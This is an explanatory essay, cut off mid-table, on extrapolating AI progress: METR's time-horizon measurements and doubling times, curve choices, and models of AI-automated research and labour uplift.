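# Will AI systems keep becoming more general and more goal-directed? Extrapolating the recent trend

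## The argument and the terms it depends on

Since the late 2010s, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have gone from doing one task each to handling many kinds of work. They also now carry out assignments that take many steps over hours or days, while earlier systems answered a request and stopped. Whether both changes will continue is a central question in AI forecasting because it affects how much human work these systems could take over and how closely people would have to supervise them.

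A simple argument for expecting both to continue runs as follows:

1. In a few years, AI systems have become much more general.
2. In the same years, they have become much more goal-directed.
3. The causes of both changes are still at work.
4. No known fundamental limit is close.
5. So both changes will probably continue.

Premises 1 and 2 are observations that anyone can check by comparing what systems did in 2019 with what they do now. Premise 2 is harder to check, because a system that finishes longer tasks may only have become more competent. Premise 3 is partly a forecast. Companies are still buying chips and hiring researchers, but the conclusion depends on their continuing to do so. Premise 4 needs the most care. It is an observation about the state of research that nobody knows of a nearby limit, but the conclusion depends on the forecast that no such limit exists.

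AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI risk, makes a modest case for premise 4. Researchers do not widely agree on any clear ingredient that present systems lack, and nobody can rule out the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that putting more computation into training similar systems will keep making them smarter. This falls well short of confirming the hypothesis. The introduction also mentions the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, who doubts that current approaches will bring fast progress, though even his estimate had shortened from "very far" to "several years".

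*But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that obstacles may remain but predicts that researchers will overcome them. As of July 2025, AI systems struggled with long-term memory and consistent planning, such as when playing the video game Pokémon. In 2019 they struggled to talk coherently, and researchers solved that problem in less than twenty years. This record is evidence for the prediction, but a list of obstacles that researchers have already overcome is a biased sample because it leaves out the ones they haven't.

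The conclusion could be false even if all four premises are true, and it gives no rate. In *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends*, the essayist Brian Tomasik defends this kind of reasoning as a default. He expects the default to be "probably wrong" somewhere because of unforeseeable events, but still thinks it sensible to start from the simple hypothesis and abandon it when the evidence requires. The default here should include new abilities, because AI systems have gained abilities they used to lack, such as writing working software, as well as improving at things they could already do. A forecaster who expects ever higher scores in coding and mathematics, but no new abilities, is therefore predicting that the trend in generality will stop.

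### Generality and goal-directedness

Generality is the range of tasks that a single system can do well without its developers rebuilding it for each one. Goal-directedness, which some writers call goal-orientedness, is how far a system's behaviour is organised around reaching an outcome. Such behaviour includes planning, persisting and correcting course.

A system can be highly goal-directed without being general, or the reverse. A chess engine chooses every move for its effect on the result and revises its plan after each reply, but it can only play chess. A question-answering model without tools can explain tax law and translate a poem, but it stops once it has answered and doesn't check whether the answer solved the user's problem.

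Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI systems on several separate scales, each running from 0 to 5. On their generality scale, level 1 is a single speciality, level 3 is success across domains that call on different cognitive abilities, and level 5 is the whole range of human cognitive tasks. A second scale grades goal complexity. Level 2 is a single goal that takes a complex sequence of actions, level 3 requires breaking a goal into subgoals, and level 4 requires balancing and ordering many of them. At level 5 a system can also generate goals of its own and interpret vague objectives. They rated four systems:

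| System | Generality | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 1 | 2 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 4 |

The car rates higher than the chatbot on one scale and lower on the other. However, goal complexity is related to goal-directedness but is not the same thing. AlphaGo is entirely directed at winning at Go, yet it rates below ChatGPT-3.5 on goal complexity because winning at Go is one unified goal.

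In current usage, an agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with little or no human input between steps. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) excludes ChatGPT alone but includes a system that receives a research question, searches for papers, filters them and summarises the findings.

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that does not always cover both generality and goal-directedness. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and choose to emphasise task performance over autonomous pursuit of goals. A date for AGI in this sense is mostly a prediction about generality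 and cannot simply be treated as a prediction about goal-directedness.

### From single-task networks to agents

For most of the 2010s, developers trained each neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights) for one task, such as recognising speech. Systems then became more general in steps. Tomasik points to DeepMind's Atari-playing system of 2015, which was more general than earlier programs written for a particular game, and to OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, a language model that could do rudimentary translation, summarisation and question answering without specific training for any of them. GPT-3, a much larger successor released in 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. In 2021 the expert panel of AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of AI, called transformers, the network design behind the GPT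 models, a promising tool for building more general systems. In late 2022 ChatGPT brought such a model to the public as a chat assistant that could discuss almost any subject, one reply at a time.

Developers then connected models to web browsers, code and other software, and trained them to reason at length before acting. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) considered GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, an "inflection point" after which models could solve many harder coding problems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that, a year later, the model of that name could run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, each handling part of the job. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting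 it so that a computer can check each step. The same model scored 64.9% on a test of simulated robotics, up from its predecessor's 27.6%. It reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, so it still could not do most of that work. Long runs can also stall for odd reasons. Willison quotes a tester of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra who found that it managed many subagents well, but that two hours into building a game level the work was "blocked" over which of two internal file names to use.

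### How developers train and measure models

Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the procedure described in *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026), the weights start out random. The model receives a sequence of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next at each point. The training program measures how good the predictions were and adjusts the weights to make the true text more likely. Repeating this over an enormous body of text teaches the model regularities that also help it predict text it has never seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards this simple process as the source of the intelligence that most other techniques only use.

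A base model is one that has only been pretrained, and its pretraining loss is its average error in predicting unseen text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the higher that probability, the smaller the loss. The average over many words is also called log-perplexity. A lower average means better prediction, but it doesn't measure how many tasks the model can solve.

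Post-training follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks, and training reinforces whatever led to successful outputs or actions. This is easiest with verifiable tasks, where a program can check success quickly and automatically, as in much of coding and mathematics. Raschka says that, roughly, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software (the harness) lets the model apply it. So a model's ability can grow while its loss barely changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's published losses differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must then have come almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason before answering.

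A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. High scores can overstate a model's ability. For example, the benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of real software repairs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Notes* (short research updates) that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written repairs that passed the automatic tests. Benchmarks also stop being informative once the best models score close to the maximum.

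A capability index avoids that second problem by estimating one score from a model's results on many benchmarks, easy and hard. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 145 in March 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 159 a year later. The units are a convention, so the difference is not a 10% gain in capability. The index also helps separate the effects of different stages of training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models whose weights anyone can download and estimated that, at the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose about half as fast over time as the best scores in that group.

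METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. AXRP's episode *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long, but the measure doesn't track how long the model itself takes.

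Two further terms describe inputs to AI progress. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, so doubling both quadruples it. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up the work of human researchers or engineers. It can be much smaller than the growth in their output. For example, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, from which METR's Thomas Kwa inferred an uplift of more than two.

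### Four curves through the same points

Extrapolating means fitting a curve to past measurements and reading off values beyond the last one. Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, so the time the quantity takes to double, called its doubling time, stays constant. In superexponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter. An S-shaped curve starts out looking exponential, straightens in the middle and flattens toward a ceiling.

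Suppose that some invented quantity stands at 10 and has begun to rise by about a tenth per year. All four shapes can describe it:

| Curve | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, with a ceiling at 20 | 10 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 14.6 | 17.6 |
| Linear | 10 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| Exponential | 10 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 | 25.9 |
| Superexponential | 10 | 11.0 | 12.2 | 18.3 | 110.0 |

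After two years the curves are within 2% of one another, close enough for ordinary measurement error to hide the difference. After ten years, the highest is six times the lowest. The superexponential curve in this example takes 5.5 years to double the first time and 2.75 years the second. It would reach infinity in year 11, so no real quantity could follow it that long. More data helps narrow the choice of curve but does little to reveal a distant ceiling, because the early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential.

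The past may also not follow a single curve. A trend break is a point after which a quantity changes at a clearly different rate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted OpenAI's losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026, the second about seven times as steep as the first. In the estimates described in *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time of time horizons fell from seven months to about three and a half, which could mean a switch to a faster exponential or part of a superexponential curve. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, but a single straight line best fit one of its four metrics, which was based on a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no external tools.

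Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Forecasters hold four broad views. Some expect progress to continue at about its recent rate, because the things that drive it will keep growing much as they have. Others expect it to speed up as AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors. A third group expects a slowdown, because computing power, energy, data and money cannot all keep growing as fast as they have. A fourth group thinks present methods have a ceiling, so systems built with them will stop short of full generality however much anyone spends on them.

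## The case that the trend will continue at its recent rate

The simplest forecast is that progress will continue at its recent rate. Its defenders argue that the trend has already continued through several changes of technique, so its record is a better guide than any argument that it must now end. They don't claim to know which technique will produce the next gains.

People who expect the trend to continue mainly cite METR's time horizon for software tasks, which has kept growing since GPT-2 in 2019. It grew as chat assistants and reasoning models arrived, and as post-training replaced pretraining as the main source of gains. Someone who predicted in 2022 that gains from pretraining would dry up could have been right about that for three years and still have been wrong to expect the trend to stop.

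Arguments for a sudden jump have misled forecasters too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) revisited some "reasonably compelling arguments" that a large scale-up of reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025. If those arguments had been right, the time horizon might have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Extending the old seven-month doubling from the best model of February 2025 would have given about an hour and a half, which was too low but much closer.

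### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025). Its 170 tasks require skills used in software engineering and research. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to infer from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, and write a program that does the conversion. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

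METR first timed people doing the tasks. It hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and recorded more than 800 attempts. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, a kind of average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers had to rely on estimates.

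Next, AI models attempt the same tasks, about eight times each. A program scores every attempt, and the researchers count it as a success if the score reaches roughly what the human experts achieved.

The third step is to fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *h* and β are fitted to the model's results. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is one half. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with *h* = 5 hours and β = 0.86, using natural logarithms, the predicted chance of success is 80% on a one-hour task, 50% on a five-hour task and 20% on a 25-hour task.

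The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to log *h*. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method does not force the points onto a line. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) object to how METR converts human time into difficulty in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, but they do not dispute the exponential growth.

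At its 50% horizon, a model may consistently succeed on some tasks and consistently fail on others. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From even odds to reliable success

For many uses, a system that fails half the time is not good enough. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve predicts an 80% success rate. A revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207.

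The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how the two are related in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human working time. The chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of length *h*, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

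P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

A model has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, and about a 6% chance of completing one four times as long. Its 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. If the 50% horizon is five hours, the 80% horizon is 97 minutes and the 99% horizon is a little over four minutes.

Since the measured 80% horizons are shorter than a third of the 50% horizons, the model is too optimistic about short tasks. Ord revised it in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as the attempt proceeds. Hamilton used a Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter *k* to the constant-risk model:

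P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If *k* is 1, the risk of failure stays constant during a task, and if *k* is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With *k* at 0.6 instead of 1, the five-hour model's 80% horizon drops to about 45 minutes and its 99% horizon to about 16 seconds, but its chance of completing a 20-hour task rises from 6% to 20%. Part of the decline in risk may come from the mix of tasks. If a model can't do some tasks at all and almost never fails at others, the attempts that last longest will mostly be on tasks it can do.

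Ord notes that METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but in one comparison the logistic curve gave a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Nobody knows, then, how long a task current models can do with near-certain success. For the extrapolation, it matters more that *k*, the Weibull curve's shape parameter, has changed little as models improved. If the shape of the curve stays the same, every horizon grows at the same rate, and models reach high reliability on a given task length after a fixed number of further doublings. A fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is 2.3 doublings, or about 15 months at the long-run rate.

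### The estimates from March 2025 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues originally found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the revised version of their paper, the horizon rises from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. It doubled nearly 12 times in a little over six years.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had human timings for only five of those. The table shows the doubling times, in days, for three fitting windows.

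| Models released | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first row is the same partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The other rows changed because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised those for newer models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the measured rate depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the models.

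By early 2026 the best models could do most of the longest tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, and models still did worse than people on some of the open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the new doubling time as about 3.6 months (110 days) and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

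### Extending the line to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, 167 hours, as a milestone. New employees often start to be productive after about a month, so a system that can handle month-long tasks might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is a convenient starting point. A work-month is 10,020 minutes, about 31 times the model's 320 minutes. Five doublings multiply a quantity by 32, so the model was almost exactly five doublings short. At 196 days each, five doublings take about two years and eight months. At 89 days, they take less than 15 months. The same starting point also gives predictions for 2026, which METR's later estimates can test:

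| Doubling time | February 2026 | November 2026 | Work-month reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 7 hours | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| 131 days | 8 hours | 36 hours | September 2027 |
| 89 days | 10 hours | 89 hours | February 2027 |
| METR's estimate | about 12 hours | about 40 hours | |

The February estimate, for Claude Opus 4.6, is higher than all three predictions, but METR's 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours was too wide to rule any of them out. The November figure, for GPT-6 Astra, is more informative. It is about twice what the long-run rate predicts, less than half of what the fastest rate predicts, and close to what the 131-day rate predicts. The comparison is rough because the 320 minutes and the work week come from different sets of tasks. From 40 hours in November 2026, two doublings of 3.6 months each would reach a work-month by about mid-2027.

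Forecasters who work closely with these data have found the recent rate hard to judge. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. After Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the estimate to over 100 hours. The best horizon in November, a work week, was at the top of the first forecast's range and well short of the second forecast, although developers still had a few weeks to release a better model.

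The starting point is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and that range alone could put the September 2027 date anywhere from April 2027 to January 2028. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would delay the September 2027 date by about six weeks.

Kwa and colleagues' own projections were later. They first expected a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. The revised version gives a central estimate of mid-2029, but adds that if progress followed the 2024–2025 trend, half the probability would fall in 2027 or even late 2026.

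A work-month here is less than it may sound, for two reasons. First, AI would succeed at tasks of that length only half the time. Assuming the usual fivefold gap between task lengths at 50% and 80% success, an 80% chance of success on month-long tasks would come in October 2029, July 2028 or September 2027 at the three rates. Second, the people METR timed were new to the projects. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If the same ratio held for long tasks, a contractor's month would be 9 to 33 hours of work for someone who knew the project well.

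### Why the trend might persist

The general reason to expect the trend to continue is that the inputs to AI development are still growing. As long as they keep growing, continued progress requires no new explanation.

Another reason to expect the trend to continue is that the gains have come from several sources. Kwa and colleagues compared 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two. Models had also become better at using tools and at logical reasoning. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4, though the tasks it failed were harder.

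Growth is steadier when it has several sources. Suppose the horizon *h* doubles every seven months, and four kinds of improvement each contribute a quarter of the growth in log *h*. If one stops, the doubling time rises only to a little over nine months. This argument is weaker if the sources are not independent. Better training methods, longer reasoning and larger models all need computing power, so a shortage of it would slow all three at once.

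Cotra also argues that the trend may continue because longer tasks are easier to divide. A person debugging a program for an hour has to keep the whole problem in mind, and couldn't usefully hand parts of it to someone else. A month-long project usually splits into pieces, and a project of several years nearly always does. Agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the work. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. But dividing the work could still mean that the later doublings are no harder than the earlier ones.

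The slope of the trend has also held up better under reanalysis than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, including failed attempts and tasks no person had completed. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the timings could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, correcting them would set the trend back by 3.3 doublings, or about two years at the seven-month rate and one year at the recent rate.

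This defence fails if AI improves at a different rate on real work. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in changing environments, but improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves of the set. METR later found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons differed in length. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For September 2026, an extrapolation from Epoch Capabilities Index scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work. According to Naam, the gap also widened between June and October. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement, and a few months is a short period for estimating a growth rate. Still, a persistent difference in growth rates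 would damage the extrapolation more than a large constant gap would.

### The choice of fitting window

The weakest point in the case is the choice of which period counts as recent. The work-month dates range from February 2027 to July 2028, depending only on the year in which the fitted line begins. Press reports of the November update gave the original chart's doubling time as four months, which is close to the rate since 2023 but much faster than the seven months that Kwa and colleagues had published.

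Fitting the trend over a longer window includes more models, so each one affects the result less, but it also averages over periods in which developers worked quite differently. Recent data better reflect current methods but include few models. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven leading models. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 135 days for that year. Five months later, METR estimated 89 days for the period since 2024.

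The choice between the long-run rate and the recent rate depends on why the trend steepened, so statistics alone can't settle it. If developers got a temporary boost from expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base, growth should slow once that training uses a large share of their computing power, and the long-run rate is the safer guide. If the causes will last, the recent rate is better. If growth is superexponential, even the 89-day rate is too slow. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, one type of superexponential, but most of the apparent speed-up came after that date or was only just becoming visible then.

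The November doubling time of 110 days falls between the estimates from the two shorter windows. This is evidence against a return to the seven-month rate so far, and it doesn't suggest that the doubling time is still shrinking, though METR's change of tasks makes small differences hard to interpret. The faster rates may also apply only to some kinds of work. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

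The choice of rate makes little difference over a few months, but it matters over longer periods. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, then two years later it would be about three months of human work at the slowest of the three rates, just under a year at the middle rate, and almost six years at the fastest.

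## The case that AI research done by AI will speed progress up

Extending a past trend assumes that whatever drives it will keep growing as before, but one driver, research effort, may start to grow faster. AI companies use AI systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so a better model adds to the effort that produces the next one. If this contribution grows quickly enough, progress will speed up, and even the fastest of METR's fitted rates will be too slow.

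The idea is old. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would set off an "intelligence explosion". Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine a version in which the stock of chips stays fixed and only software improves. Software here means everything except hardware, including network designs, training methods and data. Because this version doesn't have to wait for new chip factories, it could be especially fast. The loop has four steps:

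1. AI systems become able to do all the work of AI research.
2. They find improvements to AI software.
3. The same chips can then run more of these AI researchers, or better ones.
4. This stronger workforce looks for further improvements, which are harder to find.

Companies have not yet fully automated AI research. For now, AI mostly makes human researchers faster. That alone would speed up progress, but the speedup would compound only if the research workforce improved faster than the remaining problems got harder.

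### Whether better researchers outrun harder ideas

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which progress comes as research papers. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the next doubling takes:

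| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed, if the number triples each time | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed, if the number rises by half each time | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Each time efficiency doubles, the workforce doubles too, so progress keeps a steady pace if the next doubling takes twice as many papers as the last. If it takes three times as many, progress slows down. If it takes only one and a half times as many, progress speeds up so much that efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

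Outside the toy model, a single number, *r*, does the same job. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. One software doubling therefore requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes that many times as much new effort as the one before. Since the workforce has also doubled, the time needed changes by this factor:

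(time for the next doubling) / (time for the last one) = 2^(1/r) / 2

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. In the second case the formula gives infinite progress in less than three months, so *r* would have to fall before then, perhaps as software approached physical limits. Even when *r* is 0.7, the first five doublings make software roughly 30 times better in about 300 days, which Eth and Davidson consider broadly similar to the yearly progress of leading systems in 2025, including gains from hardware.

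Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published central estimates that include 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. In Tadepalli's own baseline, the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading companies have grown by a factor of about 2.4. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio gives an *r* of 1.07.

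That ratio measures efficiency, the amount of research AI can do per unit of computation on tasks it can already handle. Tadepalli argues that an explosion also needs fast growth in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The tasks left to humans would hold up progress if only efficiency improved, and a fixed stock of chips would be spread across more and more tasks if only capability did. Tadepalli's baseline for the returns to capability is 3.45, well above what an explosion requires, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of draws. That figure depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the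 fastest.

An *r* just above 1 would also produce a very gradual explosion. At 1.07, each doubling takes about 4% less time than the one before, so after ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the doubling time has fallen by only about a third. These estimates of *r* may also be too high, because experiments had more and more computing power during the years they cover. If that growth produced some of the efficiency gains, *r* would be lower for researchers with a fixed stock of chips.

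### How much AI speeds up researchers now

Estimates of labour uplift differ widely:

| Date | People | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Open-source developers | Tasks randomly assigned with or without AI | About 20% slower |
| February 2026 | Open-source developers | Similar experiment | 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast |
| March 2026 | Anthropic staff | Survey | 4 times |
| April to June 2026 | Anthropic staff | Inferred from code output | About 2.5 times |
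| November 2026 | Anthropic staff | Informal self-reports | About 12 times |

The highest figures come from people judging their own work. In the early-2025 experiment, the developers who were 20% slower with AI thought it had made them 20% faster. In a May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

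Experiments can be biased in the other direction. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of developers were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part. The experiment was therefore missing the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful.

People can also do a task faster without gaining much from it. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work to the respondent's team. Kwa (2026) gives examples of work that METR's staff would not have bothered to do by hand, such as making a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. AI may speed up that kind of work more than twentyfold while adding little to research.

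Kwa's estimate of 2.5 starts from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI didn't help with the other half, a standard economic formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8. The result hardly depends on how well code can replace other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding. They must then be coding more than eight times as fast to produce eight times as much, and they have more time for everything else. The quality of the code matters more. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as human code that does the same job, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2.

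A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two AI models instead of asking some people to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster with one of the models, assigned at random. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The speed-up over working without AI could be much larger. However, the experiment covers a single task with a clear score, the kind of work at which AI is strongest.

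### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Another approach is to start from the speed of progress and work backwards. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be speeding up researchers if it is the cause:

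1. **Overall progress is twice as fast.** Cotra treats progress as growth in effective compute, so both training compute and better algorithms count.
2. **Algorithmic progress is about two to three times as fast.** If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms must account for the whole speed-up. Suppose each source used to contribute half a unit of growth a year. To reach two units, algorithms must now contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of the growth, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra extends the range down to 2 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
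3. **Labour uplift is about four to nine times.** Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. A Cobb-Douglas model multiplies the two inputs, each raised to a power that represents its importance. With equal weights, the speed of algorithmic progress is L^0.5 × C^0.5, where L is labour and C is computing power. If C stays the same, labour must grow fourfold to double the speed and ninefold to triple it.
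4. **The uplift needed today is perhaps ten times.** Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new speed.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doing everything at that speed. That is more than giving each researcher a team of ten, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done.

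The weight given to labour matters most. The table shows the uplift needed for different weights, before any allowance for harder ideas:

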